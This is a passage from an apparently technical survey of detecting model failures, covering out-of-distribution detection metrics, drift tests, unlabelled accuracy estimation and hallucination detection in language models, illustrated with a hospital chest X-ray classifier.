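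A standard measure on such benchmarks is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower values are better. A false positive here is a missed warning, because the detector has accepted an unfamiliar input as familiar. The previous section used AUROC to compare correct with wrong outputs, but here it is the probability that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one.

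*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports results for many detectors on a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the results for four of them, averaged over three runs.

| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.808 | 0.793 | 54% | 57% |
| Energy | 0.811 | 0.806 | 55% | 55% |
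| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 0.742 | 75% | 68% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.805 | 0.809 | 59% | 57% |

The energy and nearest-neighbour scores were about as good as softmax, and Mahalanobis distance was worse. Every score accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images. Softmax did no worse on the near sets than on the far sets, but this depends on the model and the data. With DINOv3, a much larger vision transformer, fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs, softmax reached an AUROC of 0.817 on near sets and 0.906 on far sets.

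### False alarms when unfamiliar films are rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive. Suppose 20 of the hospital's next 1,000 films are unfamiliar, and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%, which is better than any value in the table. It flags 12 of the unfamiliar films and accepts the other 8, which no one reviews. It also flags 5% of the 980 familiar films, or 49. The radiologist therefore gets 61 alarms, about one in five of them true.

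With an FPR95 of 55%, the detector would find 9 of the 20 unfamiliar films and miss 11. If only 2 films in 1,000 were unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 43 would be correct, even with an FPR95 of 40%. The hospital could set the detector to accept 99% of familiar films instead of 95%, which would cut the false alarms from 49 to about 10, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar films.

The detector also misses most of the classifier's errors on familiar films, so an OOD score cannot replace a confidence score. If the classifier is wrong on 8% of familiar films and the alarms are unrelated to these errors, about 4 of the 49 familiar films the detector flags have a wrong output, as do about 74 of the 931 it accepts.

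### Two scores with two thresholds

Most earlier evaluations measured error detection and OOD detection separately, or applied one score to both. Li and colleagues evaluate a system that answers only if its OOD score is at least τ_OOD and its confidence score is at least τ_ID. An answer counts as good only if the image is familiar and the label is right, so every unfamiliar image that the system accepts counts as a failure.

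The team proposes two measures, in which DS stands for double scoring. DS-F1 combines precision, the share of accepted images that are familiar and correctly labelled, with recall, the number of those images divided by the number of familiar images:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. Suppose the OOD detector in the hospital passes 931 familiar films and 8 unfamiliar ones, and the confidence threshold then passes 745 of the familiar films and 5 of the unfamiliar ones. If 15 of the 745 have wrong labels, then 730 of the 750 accepted films are good answers. Precision is 730/750, recall is 730/980, and F1 is 0.84. If the classifier answered all 1,000 films, with about 902 good answers, F1 would be 0.91. Answering everything scores higher because F1 penalises sending a correctly labelled film to the radiologist as much as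 accepting an unfamiliar one. A hospital that considers the second mistake more serious should not choose its thresholds by DS-F1.

DS-AURC extends the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of familiar images that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images that are mislabelled or unfamiliar. When many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk.

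Li and colleagues used softmax as the confidence score and tried many OOD scores alongside it. The table shows DS-AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and for DeiT-B, a transformer, on ImageNet. The near and far columns cannot be compared with each other because the measure depends on how many unfamiliar images each set contains.

| OOD score added to softmax | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
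|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.4 | 367.6 | 241.4 | 98.1 |
| Energy | 198.0 | 342.0 | 240.8 | 97.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 201.8 | 355.1 | 226.2 | 77.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 197.3 | 334.7 | 229.3 | 79.1 |

The second score helped more on far sets than on near ones. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance lowered DS-AURC by 21% for far images and 6% for near ones, although it was the weakest of the four when used alone as a detector on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours lowered DS-AURC by 9% for far images and 2.5% for near ones. DS-F1 changed less. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best OOD score raised it on CIFAR-100 by 2.1 points for far images and 0.25 points for near ones. On ImageNet, the best gains were about 0.6 points for far images and 0.15 points for near ones.

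The paper concludes that OOD scores add little on near sets, but its results with the larger DINOv3 model are less clear. With DINOv3, a score called ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, lowered DS-AURC by 13% on near sets and 18% on far ones. It raised DS-F1 by slightly more on near sets than on far ones. The small gains on near sets may therefore be partly due to the features of smaller models.

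Some of the advantage of double scoring is built into the measures. The best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the best single threshold, because setting one threshold so low that every image passes leaves only the other score in use. Both measures also use thresholds chosen on the test images. Li and colleagues therefore ran a stricter experiment, choosing the thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 and testing them on CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4 with softmax alone, 24.9 with ReAct alone and 26.0 with both, so the second score still helped. Using both would have given 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test images. F1 was almost six points lower because the unfamiliar images differed from those used to set the thresholds.

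One supplementary result suggests that the search for thresholds had gaps. An image must pass both thresholds, so swapping the roles of the two scores should not change the result. But the near-set DS-F1 on CIFAR-100 was 67.5 with ViM (a score that combines features and logits) as the OOD score and softmax as the confidence score, and 47.3 with the roles reversed. The lower figure is below what softmax achieves alone, which should be impossible under the paper's definition.

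On near images, better training helped more than adding a second score. SURE+, the team's training recipe, mixes training images with one another and with textures, and averages the network's parameters over training. On CIFAR-100, with softmax as the only score, it lowered DS-AURC from 202.4 to 173.5 on near sets and from 367.6 to 314.0 on far sets. Accuracy also rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, which accounts for some of the drop in DS-AURC.

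### When detection can be learned

The results on near sets raise the question of whether enough training data would make a detector reliable. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* using the theory of probably approximately correct learning, which describes when an algorithm can get close to the best possible performance given enough examples. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

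In their definition, an algorithm A receives n familiar examples S and produces a detector A(S), which must also assign the familiar inputs to their categories. OOD detection is learnable if

E[R(A(S)) − inf R(h)] ≤ ε(n)

where R is the risk on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, inf R(h) is the lowest risk that any permitted detector h can reach, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same algorithm must satisfy this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. In ordinary classification, suitable algorithms can meet such a requirement whatever the data look like. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do so for OOD detection if every combination is allowed, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. They also prove impossibility results for data that do not overlap.

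A simplified example shows why a lack of overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs is not enough for reliable detection. Suppose films differ only in brightness, and the training films have values of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.52. A new film with a brightness of 0.48 may be an ordinary film from a gap in the sample, or it may belong to an unfamiliar type whose values fall in that gap. The training data and the new film's brightness are the same in both cases, so any detection rule gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. More training films make the gaps smaller, but unfamiliar films can still fall in the gaps that remain.

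In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the case where familiar and unfamiliar data are always more than some distance τ apart. A nearest-neighbour detector can then use τ as its threshold, accepting an input only if it is within τ of a training example. If τ is 0.05 in the brightness example, the detector accepts the film at 0.48, which must be familiar because it is only 0.03 from a training film. It flags a film at 0.60, which is 0.08 from the nearest one. The detector never accepts an unfamiliar film, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set fills in the familiar range.

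Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish uniform from non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, engineers can say in advance how many examples will be enough for any permitted distribution. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm eventually succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution, and no single limit covers all distributions. Non-uniform learning is possible if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar data, and uniform learning is possible if the familiar data also lie within a region of known size. If the familiar and unfamiliar data merely do not overlap, even non-uniform learning can be impossible, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

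Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work on benchmarks because real data often have such favourable properties. Fang and colleagues similarly find that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in both category and style, which they call far OOD. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. But a hospital does not know τ, which may be tiny for a rare disease that looks almost like a common one. The number of examples needed can also grow very quickly as τ shrinks. In ten dimensions, halving τ can multiply that number by about 1,000.

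### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues more broadly that distance scores and logit-based scores do not measure the probability that an input came from a different source, and that no adjustment can make them do so. Distance scores measure whether the network's features for an input are unusual, and logit-based scores measure how strongly the network favours one of its own categories.

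In one experiment, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from pictures of those three classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped.

To measure how well any feature-based score could do, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest model tested, trained on internet-scale image data, this classifier's error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a near set. Actual detectors did considerably worse, largely because they had no information about which features to use. Keeping only the feature combinations most useful for a given unfamiliar dataset raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis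 distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but a selection that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others.

Scores based on logits mistake some familiar images for unfamiliar ones, and some unfamiliar images for familiar ones. ImageNet photographs that show several objects get uncertain predictions because more than one label fits, and these scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, got about the same confidence as familiar photographs. Across 14 models, these scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

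The researchers dispute the argument that ensembles are better suited to the task because their members should disagree where training data are lacking. They argue that this disagreement is about which familiar label is right, and that it shrinks as familiar training data increase, even though there are still as many unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with an approximate Bayesian last layer, which represents the same kind of uncertainty, detection became worse as the training set grew.

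Another approach is to model the familiar data directly and flag inputs with a low probability density. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives the lowest density to values far from 0 on either side, so this method ranks −1.5 as more likely to be unfamiliar than 1.4, when the reverse is true. Its AUROC is 0.86, whereas flagging high values would reach 0.92. But choosing that better rule requires knowing that unfamiliar values tend to be higher.

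Faulty benchmarks may explain some poor results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, traces one such result to a mistake in building the test. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far below chance. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos and they were still in the data that defined "familiar", so the detector correctly accepted them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The preprint also cites a 2023 audit which found that, in some popular sets of supposedly unfamiliar images, more than half of the images showed objects from familiar categories.

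Such mistakes do not explain the whole problem. In a preprint, Balachandran developed a test for this fault and applied it to 24 standard benchmark pairs. The test flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the real difficulty of that pair. In 19 corrected settings, a classifier given examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated them with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector trained on familiar data alone matched it. This agrees with the finding that the features often contain the necessary information but the detector cannot select it.

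The good results on test sets far from the training data are a more practical defence, since a detector can be useful without being right about every input. Critics who raise the objection accept that some detection scores do reasonably well on benchmarks. To handle new categories, they consider adding an "anything else" category the most natural solution, provided engineers can collect examples representative of the inputs the model will receive.

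Even a perfect OOD detector would not be a failure detector, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The researchers tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, the scores based on the model's uncertainty had an FPR95 above 95%, so they almost completely failed to detect the change. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of the model's confident answers could be right. If an input belongs to a new category, every label the classifier can give is wrong and an alarm is justified. If a chest film comes from a new scanner, the researchers would usually prefer a model that reads it correctly to a detector that flags it. A detector that recognised the second hospital's scanner perfectly would send every film from it to a radiologist,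 including those the classifier had labelled correctly.

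## Estimating accuracy after deployment without labels

The second hospital wants to know how accurate the classifier is on the films it now receives. Flagging individual films as unfamiliar does not measure accuracy, because the classifier may still classify most of them correctly. Radiologists could label a sample, but that takes time, and for some predictions, such as a patient's risk of death, the correct answer is known only later. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy, or at least detect a fall in it, from unlabelled data.

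### Tests for drift

A drift test compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so engineers first reduce each film to a few numbers, such as the network's features or its softmax probabilities. They then apply a statistical test to these numbers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

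Z = max |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of films with a value of at most z. Suppose 80% of the reference films and 65% of the new ones have a pneumonia probability of at most 0.5, and the gap is no larger at any other probability. Z is then 0.15. With 300 films in each batch, chance produces a gap above 0.11 only about 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. With 50 films in each batch, the limit rises to 0.27, so a gap of 0.15 doesn't raise an alarm.

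Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on two sets of small images, which they changed by adding noise, rotating images, removing categories and in other ways. KS tests on the classifier's softmax probabilities worked best. They detected 47% of the shifts from 100 new images and 70% from 1,000, compared with 36% and 54% for tests on raw pixels. When a shift affected only a tenth of the images, the softmax tests detected it 25% of the time from 100 images.

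A change in the inputs often does not lower accuracy, so an alarm does not by itself show a hospital that its model has failed. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the new images showed objects from the opposite side to the reference images. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. The tests also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, and concluded that a model's performance is a poor guide to whether its data have drifted.

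Some tests raise alarms when nothing has changed. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no drift. The population stability index (PSI), a common industry measure that compares how values fall into ten bins, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. With 50 records and ten bins, chance produces an average PSI of about 0.18, close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. The KS test raised false alarms on 0.4 days or fewer. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even if it checks only one column, so this single-author preprint needs replication.

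Engineers can reduce false alarms from a drift test by raising an alarm only if the model's confidence has also dropped. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested this on models for tabular data. With the drift test alone, harmless shifts raised no alarm 50% of the time on average. Adding the confidence condition increased this to 83% and lowered the detection of harmful shifts only from 80% to 77%. It did not help on a set of bank marketing records, where confidence dropped sharply although the shift was harmless.

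### Average thresholded confidence

A drift test can signal drift but does not estimate accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy using average thresholded confidence (ATC). Engineers take held-out labelled films from the first hospital and choose a confidence threshold so that the share of films above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. They then estimate accuracy at the second hospital as the share of its films above the same threshold.

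The classifier is right on 920 of 1,000 films at the first hospital, so the engineers choose the confidence threshold that 92% of those films exceed. At the second hospital, 78% of films exceed it, so ATC estimates the classifier's accuracy there at 78%.

Radiologists then label 300 randomly chosen films from the second hospital. The classifier is right on 210 of them, or 70%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or about 5 percentage points. The estimate of 78% is outside the resulting range of about 65% to 75%.

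The error arises because the threshold does not separate right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose 40 of the 920 films above it at the first hospital have wrong outputs. Then 40 of the 80 films below it must have right outputs, because the engineers chose the threshold so that the number of films above it equalled the number of right outputs. At a new hospital, the estimate is correct only if the number of wrong outputs above the threshold still equals the number of right outputs below it.

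Suppose 234 of the 300 labelled films are above the threshold and 66 are below. The classifier is right on half of the 66, as before, but wrong on 57 of the 234. Its error rate on confident films is therefore 24%, compared with 4% at the first hospital. The 57 confident errors outnumber the 33 unconfident right answers by 24, which is 8% of the 300 films and accounts for the whole gap between 78% and 70%. A shortcut could cause this, for example if the second hospital's films carry a marker that the classifier associates with pneumonia.

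Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many real and artificial shifts. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for three methods. Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean maximum softmax probability, and the disagreement method counts how often two separately trained networks give the same answer.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
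|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, repeat collection of photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals (Living-17), familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals (Living-17), new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects (Nonliving-26), new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, but its estimates were still off by 11 to 18 points on new subtypes. A new subtype is a kind of image that belongs to a familiar category but is missing from the training data, such as a new breed of dog. A similar shift would occur if a hospital took a classifier trained on adults and began using it on children.

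### Disagreement between models

If two networks give different labels to the same film, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement method therefore uses the rate at which two networks disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This works if the networks' average probabilities are calibrated on the new data, but after a distribution shift they often aren't. Two networks that rely on the same misleading marker will agree on the wrong answer, and the estimated error rate will be too low.

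*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate accuracy from agreement without assuming that the two are equal. Earlier researchers had plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, and found that the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, agreement between pairs of neural networks also lies on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. Engineers can measure agreement without labels, so they can use its line to estimate the line for accuracy.

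They run several networks on familiar and new films and compute how often each pair agrees on each set. They then fit

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new films) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar films) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, a transformation that makes the points fit a line better. Finally, they put the classifier's known accuracy into the same equation. If a is 0.8 and b is −0.5, an accuracy of 92% at the first hospital becomes 0.8 × 1.405 − 0.5 = 0.624, which corresponds to 73% at the second.

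A refined version of this method also uses the classifier's agreement with the others on the new data. Its average error was 1.3 points on satellite images, compared with 1.5 for ATC, and 5.5 points on tissue slides from other hospitals, compared with 11.9 for ATC. ATC did better on the repeat collection of ImageNet photographs, with an error of 1.1 points compared with 2.1.

The method's main advantage is that engineers can check whether the agreement points lie on a line before they trust the estimate. A straight-line fit to these points explained at least 97% of the variation on the six shifts where the accuracies also lay on a line, but only 23% on the tissue slides and 42% on photographs from wildlife cameras. Baek and colleagues present the link between the two linear patterns as an observation, not a theorem, and most of their experiments used at least 150 networks per shift. Copies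 of one network saved during training also gave usable estimates, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 percentage points on two datasets, but a hospital that buys a finished classifier may not have those copies.

Another way to avoid shared mistakes is to use a second model with different training. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the classifier's predictions with those of a general-purpose model, and estimates accuracy from how closely the classifier agrees with the combination. It reports consistent improvements over earlier methods, though the classifier and the general-purpose model could still make the same mistakes.

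*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that uses disagreement to raise an alarm instead of estimating accuracy. D3M trains a last layer that produces a probability distribution over logits. The system draws many alternative sets of predictions for a batch of inputs and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's ordinary predictions. Engineers first do this for many familiar batches. The system then raises an alarm if the rate for a new batch is higher than, say, 90% of the rates for familiar batches. The method assumes that inputs that lower accuracy also increase this disagreement.

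On the tissue slides, where accuracy is known to fall, D3M raised an alarm for 89% of batches of 10 images, compared with 16% for a drift test on the classifier's outputs. With 50 images, the rates were 99% and 87%. D3M was less dependable on heart disease records, where it detected the fall in 69% of batches of 50, with a standard deviation of 33 points across training runs. The team also trained a model to predict deaths within 14 days from hospital records from before 2018. Its accuracy barely changed on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. When the team trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected the drop.

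### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data determine a classifier's accuracy only if some further assumption fixes the correct label, or the probability of each label, for every new input. Without such an assumption, the same unlabelled data are compatible with different accuracies.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 films at the second hospital show a faint shadow, and the classifier marks all of these "no pneumonia". It is right on 850 of the other 900. Its accuracy is 95% if the hospital's radiologists do not count a faint shadow as pneumonia, and 85% if they do. The films, the confidence scores and the disagreements between networks are the same under either rule, so any method that uses only these gives the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least 5 points under one of the rules. If the hospital changes from the first rule to the second, accuracy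 falls by 10 points and no drift test raises an alarm. Baek and colleagues' check also misses the change, because the agreement points stay on their line.

Assuming a particular kind of shift makes an estimate possible, but different assumptions give different estimates. Suppose that at the first hospital the classifier finds 160 of 200 pneumonia cases and correctly clears 760 of 800 healthy films. At the second hospital, it marks 500 of 1,000 films as pneumonia. For simplicity, we treat all films with the same output as alike.

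If this is covariate shift, each output is as likely to be correct as before, so 80% of the marked films show pneumonia and 95% of the cleared films are healthy. Accuracy is 87.5%, and the classifier misses 25 cases. If it is label shift, the classifier still finds 80% of pneumonia cases and clears 95% of healthy films. For it to mark 500 films, 600 patients must have pneumonia, so accuracy is 86% and it misses 120 cases. The unlabelled films cannot show which shift occurred, but other knowledge can help. For example, a new scanner suggests covariate shift, and a flu outbreak suggests label shift.

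The first calculation is a simple form of importance weighting, which gives more weight to the labelled films that resemble the new ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume, as this one does, that the link from inputs to labels has not changed. Theoretical guarantees also depend on how the labels change. According to *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), standard bounds on the error under shift contain a term that links the old labels to the new ones, which generally cannot be estimated without labels from the new data.

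### Monitoring in hospitals and audit samples

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Mayo Clinic monitors the 17 algorithms in its radiology practice, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images. Each week the team checks for drift in scanner settings and patient characteristics, using KS tests among other methods, and an alert goes out when a new scanner model appears.

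In the clearest failures that Cook and colleagues report, the weekly run counts of two algorithms fell to zero because the hospital's software had stopped sending them images. In one case, someone had changed the text label that identified the right scans. A simple count was the better monitor for these failures, because they did not involve the models' accuracy and a method that estimates accuracy from incoming images would have had none to work with.

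The Mayo team learns about wrong outputs mainly from the staff who review them. For three algorithms it also keeps the outlines that specialists have corrected, which serve as labels without extra work. This feedback is not available when no person reads the film. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that would report normal films by themselves and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those films as a continuing audit.

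An audit needs no assumption about the kind of shift, but its sample must be large enough to give a precise estimate. With 300 films, the margin of error is about 5 points at an accuracy of 70%. A margin of 2 points at an accuracy of 90% requires about 860 films. Detecting rare misses requires even larger samples. At a hospital where 20 films in 1,000 show pneumonia, the example classifier misses 4 cases among the 935 films it clears. An audit of 100 cleared films would find none of them about 65% of the time.

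To reduce the number of labels needed, Rabanser and colleagues propose training a second classifier to distinguish old films from new ones. Radiologists then label only the films that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. This method separated harmful shifts from harmless ones in their experiments. However, the labelled films are the most unusual ones, not a random sample, so the original classifier's accuracy on them can be well below its average across all the hospital's films.

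### Groups hidden in the average

Accuracy can fall sharply for one group of patients while the average stays the same. Suppose 100 of the first hospital's 1,000 films come from portable machines at the bedside, and the classifier is initially 92% accurate on both these and the other 900. A year later, it classifies 74 of the 100 bedside films and 846 of the other 900 correctly. Overall accuracy is still 92%, but accuracy on bedside films has fallen from 92% to 74%. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, recommends monitoring by subgroup for this reason.

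A random audit of 300 films would include only about 30 from the bedside machines. At 74% accuracy, the margin of error for this group would be about 16 points, so the hospital could easily miss the fall in accuracy. It can instead draw a fixed number of films from each group and weight the results by group size to get the overall accuracy. Radiologists would have to label 300 bedside films to measure accuracy on them to within about 5 points.

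A hospital can also run ATC and drift tests separately for each group, but it then needs enough reference films from that group, and for ATC those films must be labelled. The hospital must also know which groups to separate. Age, sex and scanner model are usually in the records, but a group may share a feature that nobody recorded, such as a particular implant. A group can also be defined by a single diagnosis, such as edema, which Chapagai and colleagues' classifier almost stopped reporting at Stanford.

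## Detecting wrong answers from language models and agents

An X-ray classifier chooses between two categories, but a language model can produce any text. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks a token and adds it to the text. The same answer can be worded in many ways. If a doctor asks which bacterium most often causes pneumonia caught outside hospital, "Streptococcus pneumoniae" and "the pneumococcus" are both right, because they name the same species. A detector that compares only the words would treat them as different answers.

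Varied wording also makes errors harder to count. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on factual questions and marked an answer right only if it matched a listed wording. One annotator then reviewed 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing the labels, and judged 40 to be right that the automatic check had marked wrong. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so it does not show how common such grading mistakes are overall.

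People often call a false statement from a language model a hallucination. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from a research group at Oxford, warns that the word now covers almost every kind of error and that these errors may have different causes. A detector can therefore catch one kind of hallucination and miss another.

### Token probability and stated confidence

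The token probabilities give the cheapest confidence score, because the model computes them anyway. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, but it falls with length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give only 0.36. Engineers therefore often average the logarithms over the n tokens t₁, …, tₙ:

κ = (1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

This average can be high even when one word has a low probability. If nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one that identifies the bacterium has 0.30, the average corresponds to 0.93 per token. The lowest token probability would reveal the uncertain word, but it can also be low when the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer. If the model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of three names for the pneumococcus, each answer looks uncertain, although the species has a total probability of 0.9.

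Engineers can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "90%", but Terven and colleagues cite research which found that these numbers are often too high. In another method, P(True), engineers give the model its own answer and prompt it to judge whether the answer is true. The score is the softmax probability of the token "True", computed over only "True" and "False".

Terven and colleagues tested P(True) with the open model Qwen3-14B on 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The system answered only if the score was above a threshold, and they tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Across both settings it answered 71% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. Calibrated scores would have kept the error rate below 35% at the lower threshold and below 15% at the higher one. After the team recalibrated the score on 500 other questions, the error rate fell to 23%, but the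 system answered only 20% of the questions, and only two of the 2,000 answers passed the higher threshold. Recalibration did not change the ranking of answers by score, so the AUROC stayed at 0.78. On NQ-Open, a second question set, the AUROC was only 0.65.

### Semantic entropy

A model that has no reliable information about a fact often gives a different answer each time it is asked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

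Semantic entropy measures this kind of variation while ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) present it as a general method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The system asks the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other. Finally, the system computes the ordinary entropy H(p), where p is the share of answers in each group.

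Suppose the model answers the question about pneumonia ten times. Seven answers name the pneumococcus in various wordings, two name Haemophilus influenzae and one names Mycoplasma pneumoniae. The entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 nats if each had a different one.

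In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with average token probability on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When both methods were set to withhold the same number of answers, 85% of those withheld for high semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% of those withheld for low token probability. However, semantic entropy requires generating several answers to every question and comparing their meanings.

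If the model names Haemophilus influenzae ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero and the method does not flag the false answer. Farquhar acknowledges in the university's announcement of the method (University of Oxford, 2024) that it will not catch consistent mistakes. He considers confident, systematic failures the most dangerous kind. The method can also raise false alarms. If the doctor asks for one example of a bacterium that causes pneumonia, the model could give ten different correct answers, and the entropy would be high.

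### Signals inside the network

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer is right, roughly as ConfidNet does for an image classifier. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, and engineers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a variant that predicts semantic entropy from the activations, so the model doesn't have to generate repeated answers.

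A probe may find evidence that has too little influence on the output. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They used questions with no known answer, questions about a passage that did not contain the answer, and questions that required several documents, one of which was missing. They also included answerable questions for each type.

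The researchers listed the tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the first word of "Unsure". Before the model writes anything, they compute a margin:

Δ = (highest logit among all other tokens) − (highest logit among abstention tokens)

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer rather than abstain, and the sign of Δ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. For one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a Δ of 3.25, which means the leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token.

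The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had some information about which questions were answerable. Yet Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Because Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's components, the team could look for the cause by attaching an adjustable gate to each component. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate or to close every gate, and kept the components whose gates resisted that pressure.

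This circuit contained about 5% of the median model's components. Those that promoted answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the margin in favour of answering. When the abstention components were moderately amplified, the models answered a third fewer unanswerable questions, but the rate of needless abstention rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

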